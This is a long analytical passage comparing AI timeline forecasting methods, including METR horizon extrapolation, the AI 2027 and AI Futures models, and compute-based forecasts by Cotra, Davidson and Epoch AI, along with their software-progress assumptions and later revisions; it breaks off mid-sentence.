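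Across the whole model, the rising probability delayed the median date by only five months. Another revision, which better modelled the diminishing returns to research as AI takes over more of the work, delayed it by 13 months. Together the May changes moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029.

titotal then found a mistake in the same part of the model. Lifland had estimated that AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 in early 2025 and that superhuman coders would speed it up by 8.5. Halfway between these points, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06. He had meant to interpolate only the extra speed above normal, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1.87 at the halfway point. Run backwards, the faulty version had AI slowing down research in earlier years, which is how titotal noticed that something was wrong. Correcting it alone delays the median by about nine months.

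According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Most of the delay came from how the model treats AI's effect on research, although much of the public argument was about the shape of the horizon curve. Even after these corrections, Lifland wrote in December 2025 that he should have put more than 45% on superexponential growth. He did choose a slightly gentler version for the next model, in which each doubling needs a median of 8% less progress than the one before.

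titotal also objected to the forecasters' use of the word "exponential". In simulations with exponential growth, the horizon still rose faster than exponentially over time, because AI sped up research. The forecasters had meant that each doubling takes the same amount of progress, however quickly that progress comes, and they edited the forecast to make this clearer.

### Calendar time or effective compute

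The same 10% reduction per doubling gives different forecasts depending on whether it applies to calendar time or to AI progress. The *AI 2027* simulation applies it to progress, measured in months at the 2024 pace. The first doubling takes 4.5 months of progress, which developers can make in less than 4.5 calendar months if research speeds up. The chart published with the scenario applied a similar rule to calendar time, with each doubling taking 15% less time. The forecasters later described the higher percentage as a crude allowance for AI speeding up research, so the 15% combines a claim about tasks with one about software. They also found a coding error in that chart and agreed they should have used a curve from the model itself.

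Applying the rule to effective compute instead of the calendar changes the forecast when software progress speeds up or slows down. The simulation assumes that software supplies half of the growth in effective compute in 2024. If software's growth rate then halves, effective compute grows at three quarters of its former pace, and the task horizon takes 49 months instead of 37 to reach ten work-years. If AI doubles software's growth rate, the horizon gets there in 25 months. The rule gives 37 months in every case when applied to the calendar, because that curve has no term for software.

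Even when the curve is drawn against calendar time, something has to shorten the doublings. On the 10% curve, the horizon has to double about every 25 days by the time it reaches ten work-years. If γ stays at 0.454, the value that Whitfill and colleagues measured, and training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, software would have to improve more than a billionfold a year. If γ instead rises as the 10% rule implies, it reaches about 2.5 at that point, and software progress of about 14-fold a year is enough. That rate is high, but it is the same rate needed at the start of the curve. Anyone who draws the 10% curve against calendar time is therefore relying almost entirely on the claim about tasks, unless they expect software to improve at an extraordinary rate.

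The infinite-horizon argument is also a reason to plot horizons against effective compute. If its premises hold, the horizon becomes infinite at the level of effective compute developers need to build an AGI. The date depends on how quickly software progress and compute growth bring them to that level.

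## Whether compute-based models are more open about software progress

The infinite-horizon argument places AGI at a finite but unspecified amount of effective compute. In a compute-based model, the forecaster estimates how much effective compute would be enough to train an AGI, then forecasts AGI for the year developers are projected to reach that amount. Because better methods raise effective compute, the forecaster has to choose a rate of software progress. One criticism of horizon extrapolation is therefore that it hides an assumption about software progress that is explicit in compute-based models.

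### The software assumption in four models

Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors (2020) forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact matching that of the Industrial Revolution. She asked how much computation it took to "train" the human brain, and used the answers to estimate the compute needed with 2020 methods. According to a summary by Epoch AI, the lowest of her six anchors is about 10^28 calculations, somewhat more than a brain performs between birth and age 32. The highest, about 10^41, is based on the computation of nervous systems over the whole of evolution. She assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years, or about 1.3-fold progress a year, up to a cap. Her median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

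Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) adds the effect of AI on research. Davidson estimates that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. In his model, each doubling of research input gives 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, so software progress starts near Cotra's rate and speeds up as investment grows and AI takes over research tasks.

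Epoch AI's Direct Approach model (2023) starts from the rate of progress in image recognition, about 2.5-fold a year, and adjusts it for how much faster or slower progress towards transformative AI might be. The adjustment factor comes from an internal poll of Epoch AI's staff. Multiplying the logarithm of the rate by the poll's median, about 0.66, lowers the rate to 1.8-fold a year. The technical appendix has a base rate of 3.5-fold, apparently left over from an earlier version, which would make the final rate 2.3-fold.

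Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy, with investment paying for chips and research while AI gradually takes over tasks. By default, software efficiency doubles about once a year at first. Progress then slows as methods improve, and extra research spending offsets only part of the slowdown. The table of default settings limits the total gain to 10,000-fold, but the text explaining those settings gives a limit of 100,000-fold.

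The table compares these inputs with a horizon extrapolation like the one METR published. "Merged" means that the input affects the slope of the trend line but has no separate value.

| Input | Cotra | Davidson | Direct Approach | *GATE* | Horizon extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute AGI needs | Stated: 10^28 to 10^41, by anchor | Stated: 10^36 | Stated: a range from a scaling law | Stated: 10^36.5 | Absent; a task length takes its place |
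| Spending on compute | Stated: doubles every 2 years after 2025 | Stated: speeds up as AGI nears | Stated: grows up to a share of world output | Calculated inside the model | Merged |
| Hardware price | Stated: halves every 2.5 years | Stated: falls with research | Stated: follows the trend in chips | Stated: 27.5% more compute per dollar a year at first | Merged |
| Software progress per year | Stated: 1.3× | Stated: about 1.3× at first | Stated: 1.8× to 2.3× | Stated: 2× at first | Merged |
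| Limit on software progress | Stated: 100× to 100,000×, by anchor | Stated | Stated: median 160,000× | Stated: 10,000× or 100,000× | Absent |
| Effect of AI on research | Absent | Stated | Absent | Only through investment | Merged |
| Link from effective compute to capability | One threshold | Share of tasks automated | One threshold | Share of tasks automated | Merged, as γ |

Differences between forecasts are easier to see when their assumptions are stated as numbers. METR's original trend implies 3.5-fold software progress per year, which would make methods about 100 times better in the 3.7 years between o3 and a one-month horizon. Under the default settings of *GATE* with the 10,000-fold limit, a 100-fold gain takes about 23 years at constant research spending, or 12 years if spending doubles every year. The two forecasts therefore differ sharply on software progress. A reader can work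 out the *GATE* figures from its published settings, but needs outside estimates of γ and compute growth to work out the figure for the horizon forecast.

*GATE* also has a separate term for inference. By default, using 100 times as much computing power on a task counts as much as training with 10 times as much. Its software rate therefore excludes gains from longer reasoning, which the rate calculated from METR's trend includes.

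### Whether an unstated rate is a hidden assumption

The objection to horizon extrapolation is that compute-based models have a parameter for software, horizon extrapolations have none, and a forecast that depends on an unstated quantity hides an assumption.

All four models have a software parameter, but compute-based forecasts have not always included one. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg based their early forecasts on when computers would match the brain's operations per second. According to the AI Futures Project, Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010 and later moved the date to 2040, while Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, both expected it in the late 2020s. The group thinks these forecasts have held up well compared with what others would have said at the time. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates are closer to many current forecasts than Cotra's 2050, although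 her model included algorithmic progress and she had twenty more years of data.

The parameter also covers less than its name suggests. *GATE* reduces algorithmic progress to a single number and leaves out the availability and quality of data, as its researchers acknowledge. It does not allow for methods that save more compute at larger scale. Someone who believes that better data produced much of the recent progress has no setting for that belief.

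METR's trend line has no software term. Some other horizon forecasts, including those from the AI Futures Project, model software separately, so the criticism that software is left out applies only to forecasts that simply extend the trend.

The claim that an unstated quantity must be a hidden assumption is the weakest, because a forecast can rely on a total without assuming a value for each part. A planner deciding how many schools to build might extend a town's decades-long trend of 2% annual growth. The planner relies on births, deaths and migration continuing to add up to 2%, but does not assume any particular birth rate. A horizon forecaster likewise relies only on the combined effect of compute, software and γ staying the same.

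The planner's forecast would be harder to defend if the town's main employer announced it was closing. Migration would fall, and the 2% trend could continue only if births rose enough to make up for the loss. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow but still extends METR's line is in the same position. The charge is fair in this case because the forecast now depends on faster software progress or a higher γ, perhaps without the forecaster noticing. It is much less fair to someone who says openly that the line combines several causes and expects the combination to last.

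### What splitting the trend can cost

A defender of horizon extrapolation can also reply that METR measured the combined rate directly. The separate rates are much less certain, so a forecaster who combines separate estimates may be less accurate than one who extrapolates the measured trend.

For example, if training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and γ is the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues measured, Cotra's figure of 1.3-fold software progress a year gives a horizon doubling time of 329 days. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress across all of training, tenfold a year, gives 149 days. Both results fall outside METR's interval of 166 to 240 days, even though the inputs came from careful work.

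This problem disappears if the forecaster chooses the parts so that they add up to the observed trend, as Whitfill and colleagues did. If all the inputs keep growing at the same rates, the split forecast gives the same date as extending the trend line. Splitting helps only when the forecaster expects the growth rate of an input to change, and the forecast is then only as reliable as the estimate of how much that input contributed to the trend.

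### Guesses about what AGI requires

Compute-based models are less open about other assumptions. Their forecast of when AGI arrives depends on how much effective compute it needs, which nobody can test before AGI exists. Davidson used 10^36 calculations, in line with Cotra's report, and *GATE* took 10^36.5 from Cotra. Three of the four models therefore rest on roughly the same guess, so their agreement is not independent support for it.

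Cotra's requirement itself depends on a guess about task length. She put 65% of the weight on three anchors for neural networks about as powerful as the brain, which differ in their "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the AI has made it better or worse. Epoch AI's summary gives a median requirement of about 10^32 calculations if the horizon is up to 15 minutes, and about 10^37 if it is between 12 days and 32 years. This 100,000-fold difference was the largest source of uncertainty in her report.

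The Direct Approach contains a similar choice. It uses a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its size and training data, to estimate when an expert judge could no longer tell the AI's writing from a person's. The longer the text the AI must produce without being identified, the more compute it needs. Epoch AI's staff thought an AI that could write scientific papers would be transformative, so they chose the length with that in mind, using an internal poll with a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (pieces of words). In another poll, their median estimate was that a human judge needs 53 times as much text as a perfect one. They call this ratio perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model. Because the method gives an upper limit, they also shifted the whole distribution downward. The median date is 2029, but the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2025 and 2084.

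The threshold in a horizon extrapolation is no more certain, and the AI Futures Project describes choosing it as guessing. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval for the horizon of a superhuman coder spans almost 14 doublings, or nearly eight years at METR's 207-day doubling time.

The compute requirement is about as uncertain. *GATE* lets users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41 calculations, a range based on Cotra's distribution. If effective compute grows about 10.7-fold a year, a recent estimate, crossing that range also takes nearly eight years. The two ranges describe different milestones, and the other is an interval rather than a set of values users can choose. Still, they give little reason to think that either kind of forecaster knows the required threshold much more precisely.

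Compute-based and task-horizon forecasts differ in what evidence could improve their guesses about what AGI requires. METR can measure the horizon of each new AI model, and researchers can check whether models with a given horizon automate the work a forecaster expected them to. The AI Futures Project therefore considers benchmark trends better evidence about the compute AGI needs than comparisons with the brain. Moving from METR's tasks to real work still requires judgment, but the forecaster can revise that judgment as AI systems improve.

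Davidson's model and *GATE* also need a rule for how effective compute turns into useful ability before AGI. In *GATE*, the share of tasks that AI can do stays at 10% until effective compute passes a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute to 100%. The researchers say they have only weak evidence for where the rise begins. This rule plays much the same part as γ does in a horizon forecast, but Whitfill and colleagues at least measured γ on existing models.

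### What Cotra's forecast got wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, checks the inputs to Cotra's forecast against what happened. It uses John Crox's comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's later data. Both forecasters were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly compute would get cheaper. They did not account for developers training for longer, which also increased compute. Their largest error was on software progress, which they expected to be about 30% a year and Epoch AI estimated at 200%, or threefold.

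Altogether, they had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figures gave 10.7-fold. Software accounts for roughly three quarters of that gap. The rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025 come to only about 2.4-fold a year, probably because she expected an early surge in spending to fade. Software still accounts for more than half of the gap between that lower rate and Epoch AI's.

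Cotra's mistake is easy to trace because she explained where the number came from. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less compute than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra then lengthened the halving time to two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test like this one but not for transformative AI, which might also require progress on several separate problems.

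That adjustment explains less than a third of the software error. Without it, she would have assumed about 1.7-fold progress a year, still far below threefold. Most of the error came from her choice of evidence. Alexander points to later research showing that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 image-recognition system had become an easy task.

Cotra warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on the other main parts of her model. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out the same weakness, though mainly to support an argument about hardware. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly expected software to improve faster than the model assumed. He also objected that the model used single fixed values for software efficiency and hardware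 prices instead of distributions, which made it overconfident. It gave only about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030. Because the model left out the uncertainty in its rate of software progress, stating that rate openly did not help readers much.

Other people could also test her inputs separately. In the XPT forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, answered questions about several of the same quantities. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with her assumptions on hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Nobody could check METR's line this way, because it has no such inputs.

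Alexander concludes that correcting the software estimate alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. A simplified calculation supports this. He puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at about twelve factors of ten. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2020, it covers that distance in 2041. Raising software progress to threefold a year moves the date to 2033, and also correcting compute growth moves it only to 2031.

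But this works only if software can keep improving threefold a year, and Cotra also capped the total gain, at 1,000-fold for her middle neural-network anchor. At threefold a year from 2020, developers would have reached that cap in 2026, and compute would have had to supply the remaining nine factors of ten. The date would then be about 2040, hardly earlier than in the original calculation. Cotra's low cap therefore mattered as much as her low rate. A horizon extrapolation contains no cap, so a reader cannot tell whether its author expects software progress to reach a limit.

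The threefold figure that Alexander treats as the actual rate is also uncertain. The interval around Ho and colleagues' estimate extends down to 1.5-fold a year, and if that were the true rate, Cotra's 1.3-fold would have been only a small error. There is good evidence that her figure was too low, but how far off it was is still uncertain.

### How Davidson's dates moved

The AI Futures Project says Davidson's model originally predicted AGI around 2040, while Alexander says 2043. With newer data on compute and software, it predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander reports that Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers gave 2030, and he attributes the change to faster growth in effective compute.

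Crox had changed two inputs, however. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034 on its own. Lowering the effective compute needed for AGI from 10^36 calculations to about 2 × 10^32 moved it to 2032 on its own. Both changes together gave late 2028, and averaging over a wider set of scenarios gave about 2030.

Crox based the lower requirement on a judgment that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible and called the number hard to ground in data. The update also corrected the rate of software progress, which people could check against measurements, but replacing one guess about the requirement with another moved the date further than that correction did.

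Even the software correction needed an additional assumption, because Davidson's model has no setting for the software rate itself, only for growth in research inputs and for how much progress they produce. To get threefold progress a year, Crox left the returns to research at 1.25 and assumed that research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year. If inputs have actually grown more slowly, the returns must be higher to match the same past software rate, and the model would then predict a stronger effect when AI starts doing research.

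Nobody can yet say whether the updated dates are right. Alexander notes only that 2030 matches the current mood among forecasters. Horizon extrapolation has a shorter record, and its early forecasts, like Cotra's 2020 report, expected slower progress than occurred. Forecasters could trace most of Cotra's error to a rate of software progress that she had written down. But they still disagree about whether software progress, a rise in γ or the choice of tasks explains why METR's trend steepened.

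## Horizon forecasts that model software separately

Since *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project has tried to use METR's horizon data without leaving software progress implicit in the trend. It uses the trend to estimate how capable an AI must be to take over a lab's coding, then uses separate assumptions about compute and software to estimate how quickly AI will get there. It has revised those assumptions several times, and its forecast dates have moved by years in both directions.

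### Progress in months at the 2024 pace

In the April 2025 model, which counts progress in months at the 2024 pace, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that software supplied half of AI progress in 2024 and compute the other half. AI speeds up only the software half. With m as the AI R&D uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research, the pace of progress relative to 2024 is

pace = 0.5 + 0.5 × m

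Lifland expected a superhuman coder to give an uplift of 8.5, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40. Jurkovic estimated 5.5, with an interval of 2 to 20. An uplift of 8.5 makes the overall pace 4.75, so each calendar month brings nearly five months of progress. If software had supplied only a quarter of progress in 2024, the same uplift would raise the pace to 2.9.

The uplift measures the speedup in algorithmic progress, which is smaller than the increase in researchers' output. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that AI agents that made researchers 50% more productive might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, because experiments also need computing power. In the simulation, the uplift starts near 1.1 and rises exponentially towards 8.5, so AI covers most of the distance while the uplift is still small. The table applies the formula to the two main growth patterns for a horizon that grows from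 15 minutes to ten work-years.

| Growth pattern | Months at the 2024 pace | Calendar months, uplift as intended | Calendar months, uplift as coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 73 | 48 | 38 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 37 | 24 | 19 |

The last column includes the interpolation error that titotal found. Adding about three months to its dates for cost, speed and unreleased models brings them within about a month of January 2027 and September 2028, the dates the AI Futures Project reports for the model's median settings. The uplift cuts the wait by about a third, as intended.

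Lifland put more weight on a second method, which starts from the date when AI reaches the top human level on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning tasks. It then adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps between that benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. His median estimates for the gaps total about 43 months at the 2024 pace, and the same kind of uplift shortens them.

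The assumed 50% share ties software's growth rate to that of compute, so if training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, methods improved 4.5-fold too. Whitfill and colleagues later derived a similar share, 47%, from horizon data, though their interval is wide.

### Diminishing returns and the 55% share

A more serious problem with the April model was that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software's growth rate doubled for as long as the AI was in use, however far methods had already advanced. In May 2025 Lifland replaced this with an assumption Davidson had used, that each doubling of total research effort gives the same amount of software progress.

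Suppose software improves threefold a year and each doubling of total effort gives 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, as in Davidson's model. If AI then permanently doubles the effort going into research, software improves ninefold a year in the April model. In the May model the rate also starts at ninefold, but it falls to about fourfold after a year and returns towards threefold. AI's total contribution in the May model is a 2.4-fold improvement, or nine and a half months of ordinary software progress. Software keeps improving faster than before only if the uplift keeps rising. Switching from the April model to the May model, with no other changes, delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by 13 months.

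Lifland also raised software's starting share from 50% to 55%, a figure he explains in *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (Lifland, 2025). Reductions in the compute needed to match an existing model suggested progress of 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year on general tests and more than tenfold in mathematics and coding. Gains in ability at similar compute suggested about fourfold for Alibaba's Qwen models, based on very few data points. He combined these into a rough figure of fourfold.

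He then raised it to 6.3-fold to allow for methods that save more compute at larger scale, as the transformer did when it replaced the LSTM. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, 6.3-fold software progress gives software a share of 55%. Without that increase, the share would be 48%, slightly below the figure he was revising. He was highly uncertain about how large the increase should be, and it looks doubtful for the years METR's trend covers, because Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern transformer's advantage over an early one hardly changed with size.

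The exact share mattered little. Raising it to 55% brought the median forward by one month, and allowing for uncertainty about it delayed the median by three months. Lifland warns that the simulations are too noisy to trust differences of a month or two.

He also specified how growth in the inputs would slow. Training compute would keep growing 4.5-fold a year through 2027, then slow to 1.55-fold a year by 2031. Growth in the number of researchers, adjusted for quality, would fall from 50% a year to 10% over a few years from 2028. Neither schedule moved the median of the horizon method, probably because the new median, February 2029, came so soon after the slowdown began. The schedules matter more to the later half of the forecast, whose 90th percentile was 2052.

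### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with a single model, the AI Futures Model. Its milestone is the automated coder, which can replace a lab's whole coding staff. The model tracks effective compute, A × C. One part converts effective compute into a time horizon, and another calculates software progress.

The first part starts from the present. Let b be the rise in the natural logarithm of effective compute that the next doubling of the horizon needs, and let d be the factor by which that requirement changes with each doubling. The rise needed for n doublings is

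b × (1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1))

If d is 1, every doubling needs the same proportional increase in effective compute, which is the power law that Whitfill and colleagues assumed, with γ constant at 0.693/b. If d is below 1, each doubling needs a smaller proportional increase than the last and γ rises, while the reverse happens if d is above 1. Lifland's median for d was 0.92, which gives the 8% reduction per doubling. At that value the sum cannot exceed 12.5 × b, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite amount of effective compute.

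To set b, the forecasters estimate how fast the horizon is doubling now and how fast effective compute is growing. Lifland's median for the current doubling time was 5.5 months. His May estimates were 6.3-fold a year for software progress and 4.5-fold for compute, so effective compute grows 28-fold a year, or 4.6-fold in 5.5 months. One doubling of the horizon therefore requires a 4.6-fold increase in effective compute, which gives a γ of 0.45. Whitfill and colleagues got nearly the same value from Llama and Qwen. The match is partly luck, since fourfold software progress a year would give 0.52.

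The second part calculates software progress from research inputs in a loop:

1. As effective compute rises, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve.
2. Human and AI labour combine across all the tasks. AI can only slightly make up for a task it cannot do, so the unautomated tasks hold back the rest.
3. Adding coders in parallel brings diminishing returns. Speed rises with roughly the square root of coding labour L, so four times the labour gives twice the speed.
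4. Coding speed combines with experiment compute, E, to give the rate at which the lab gets through experiments. Ten times the experiment compute counts as about 4.5 times.
5. Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, multiplies that rate to give research effort, R.
6. Research effort improves the methods, which raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

Step 4 uses a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity production function:

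experiment rate = [a × E^(0.65ρ) + (1 − a) × L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on compute, and ρ is about −0.155, which makes coding labour and compute weak complements. A fixed supply of experiment compute therefore limits how fast a lab can work, however much coding labour it has. The forecasters are very unsure where this limit is, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour.

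Step 6 has the form

growth rate of A = R / A^β

where β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. For software to keep improving at a steady rate, research effort must grow at β times that rate. Anyone who extends METR's line at constant γ and constant compute growth is assuming that labs will supply this growing effort. In the AI Futures Model the forecaster has to say where it will come from.

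The loop greatly weakens the effect of today's AI. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, AI assistance was equivalent to having 1.8 times as many software engineers. Taking the square root reduces that to 1.34 times the coding speed, and once experiment compute and research taste are included, software research goes only 1.1 times as fast. With software accounting for 55% of progress, effective compute grows about 5% faster than it would without AI.

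The AI Futures Project reports that software accounts for the majority of progress towards AGI in most of its model's simulations. Lifland acknowledges that the model assumes progress in training data stays proportional to progress in algorithms. He suspects that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecast a little, especially if developers cannot fully rely on AI-generated data. For this reason, and because of the chance of undiscovered mistakes, he moved his own median for an automated coder from the model's late 2030 to 2032.

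### Why the date moved by up to five years

With Lifland's median settings, the new model gives a superhuman coder in December 2031. The original *AI 2027* horizon model gave September 2028 with exponential growth and January 2027 with superexponential growth, so the new date is 3.25 to 5 years later. The forecasters broke down the five-year difference because their new median settings are also superexponential.

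| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in the leading lab's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input to research | 1 year |
| Updated settings, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this came from new evidence about horizons, which was that the 80% horizon had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted. Nearly all the rest came from the forecasters changing their views on how research works and what resources it would have.

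Part of the two-year delay in the first row comes from diminishing returns. The forecasters write that their old model "implicitly" assumed that exponential growth in software efficiency was not getting harder to achieve, and add, "We didn't realize this implicit assumption and have now fixed it." The delay is measured against the April 2025 version, so it overlaps with the 13-month correction that Lifland made in May.

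The other part comes from how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. In the old model, AI's uplift rose smoothly from its current value to 8.5. The new model calculates uplift from the tasks AI can do, and gets much lower values in between. The interpolation error accounts for about half of that gap.

*AI 2027* included a 50% software share and an 8.5-fold uplift, so its forecasters could reasonably say that they modelled software progress. But much of the problem with the forecast came from its assumption that software never got harder to improve. That assumption was not among the listed inputs, and a reader would have had to examine the simulation's formula to find it.

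### How much depends on the difficulty parameter

The most influential number in the new model is d, the factor by which each doubling on the horizon curve gets easier or harder. In early 2026 Kwa found that varying d could move the date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which he wrote for METR, gives this sensitivity as a main reason to stop using time horizons as an input.

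The table gives the number of months until AI reaches the task horizon that each forecaster thought an automated coder would require. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate of that horizon was three work-years, and Lifland's was 125 work-years. The calculation starts from a horizon of half an hour and a current doubling time of 5.5 months, and assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate.

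| Progress needed for each doubling | Three work-years | 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 15% less than the one before (d = 0.85) | 33 | 35 |
| 8% less (d = 0.92) | 47 | 55 |
| The same (d = 1) | 75 | 104 |

As with the 10% rule, the required horizon matters little when doublings quickly get easier, and much more when d is 1. The full model spreads the dates further because effective compute grows more slowly in the 2030s, when an exponential curve still has many doublings to go. With Kokotajlo's other settings, switching from superexponential to exponential growth delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

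Kokotajlo doubts that he should hold those other settings fixed. By the definition he finds natural, an AI has a horizon of a month if people should use it for tasks much shorter than a month and hire a person for tasks much longer. An AI better than people at every length then has no finite horizon, so an exponential trend would never reach that level. Keeping the trend exponential requires a different definition of the horizon, and therefore a different estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs. Changing d while keeping the old requirement mixes the two definitions. This probably exaggerates the forecast's sensitivity to d, though nobody has measured d either.

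### Kwa's model without time horizons

Kwa's alternative has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It forecasts f, the share of AI research and development that AI can do, directly from effective compute:

f = σ(v × (log X − log X₅₀))

X is effective compute, σ is the logistic function, and X₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work. The parameter v sets how fast automation rises. Software progress comes from

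growth rate of A = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ / A^β

where L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. Once AI can do a task, Kwa assumes it never slows the work down, so people concentrate on what is left. If AI does 75% of the work, the same staff gets through the remaining quarter four times as fast. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute.

He calls his inputs educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around. He assumes that in January 2026 software was improving fivefold a year and AI was doing between a quarter and a half of the work. He also assumes that moving from 50% to 73% automation takes a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute, and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

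A rough calculation comes close to Kwa's result. With values in the middle of his ranges, going from 37.5% automation to 99% requires about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until late 2031. The model's median for 99% automation is 2032, which suggests that the speedup from AI's help with research nearly cancels out the drag from slowing compute growth and diminishing returns. Kwa deliberately left out superexponential growth and full automation, so the result requires neither.

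The software rate is now explicit, and the forecast depends on it. Under the same rough calculation, threefold software progress a year puts 99% automation in early 2033, while tenfold puts it in mid-2030. Published estimates of software progress differ by more than the gap between these two rates. Kwa names two key uncertainties, the measurement of algorithmic progress and how effective compute turns into automation of real tasks. In his sensitivity analysis, the settings that delay automation most are a v at which automation rises slowly and a β at which software quickly becomes harder to improve. The balance between labour and compute has little effect, since both are growing fast.

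Kwa thought that measurements of uplift, such as randomised trials and surveys of lab employees, could narrow the forecast much more than horizons can. In his model uplift is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of work that AI does, so AI that does half the work doubles the output of the people doing the rest. Lifland doubted that such measurements would be much tighter than horizons. He also thought the model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his own overall view was less certain than the model's forecast.

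Kwa answered that even rough guesses about uplift rule out the latest dates. He took an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 from the AI Futures Project's website, equivalent to 37.5% automation, and assumed that automation was at most 20% a year earlier. On his S-shaped curve, automation would then reach 95% about four years after the start of 2026 if capability keeps rising as fast. Even with slower growth, he thought the date would be before about 2045.

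Lifland replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or its trend, and that the S-shaped curve was uncertain. He corrected the website's figure to 1.8. With that figure, Kwa's argument gives 2.7 years instead of four. A small revision to one subjective estimate therefore moves the date by more than a year, which supports Lifland's doubts about precision. The correction also helps Kwa's case against the latest dates, because it suggests faster automation. The two agreed that forecasting directly from uplift could plausibly become the better method by the end of 2026.

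### The 2026 revisions

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's larger task suite and added results for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

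Most of the shift came from the shorter doubling time. In the simplified calculation above, with d at 0.92, shortening the doubling time to four months brings the date forward by 13 months, and lowering the required horizon brings it forward by another two. These 15 months make up most of the year and a half by which Kokotajlo's median moved.

This revision also depends on an assumption about why the horizon started growing faster. If a doubling takes four months instead of 5.5 and the forecaster leaves the growth of effective compute unchanged, each doubling requires less effective compute in the forecasting model. On Lifland's 2025 rates, γ rises from 0.45 to 0.62 and stays at least that high. In December, Kokotajlo had favoured a different explanation, that scaling up reinforcement learning gave a temporary gain. If that explanation is right, the April forecast is too early, because the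 model treats a temporary speedup as a lasting property of tasks.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead made coding uplift their preferred method. The AI Futures Project describes the horizon method as having "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. The forecasters now also estimate the required effective compute from coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, and each chooses their own weights for combining the three methods.

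In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current coding uplift at 2, the doubling time of (uplift − 1) at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. So (uplift − 1) has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for an automated coder. Using an uplift of 32 for the automated coder, the median in the full model, would add less than four months.

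Current uplift is harder to estimate. Kokotajlo's lower bound is 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study. That study probably underestimated uplift because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030. Anthropic employees estimated an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which would move the date to September 2027.

Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after a correction for an unusually strong model. Some of this rise may come from comparing different people and different averages, because the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo's choice of a five-month doubling time allows for some of this. He also argues that employees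 who exaggerate by a constant amount would not distort the trend.

Extending uplift along the calendar also brings back the hidden software rate. Under Kwa's formula, uplift minus 1 equals f/(1 − f), which is a power of effective compute:

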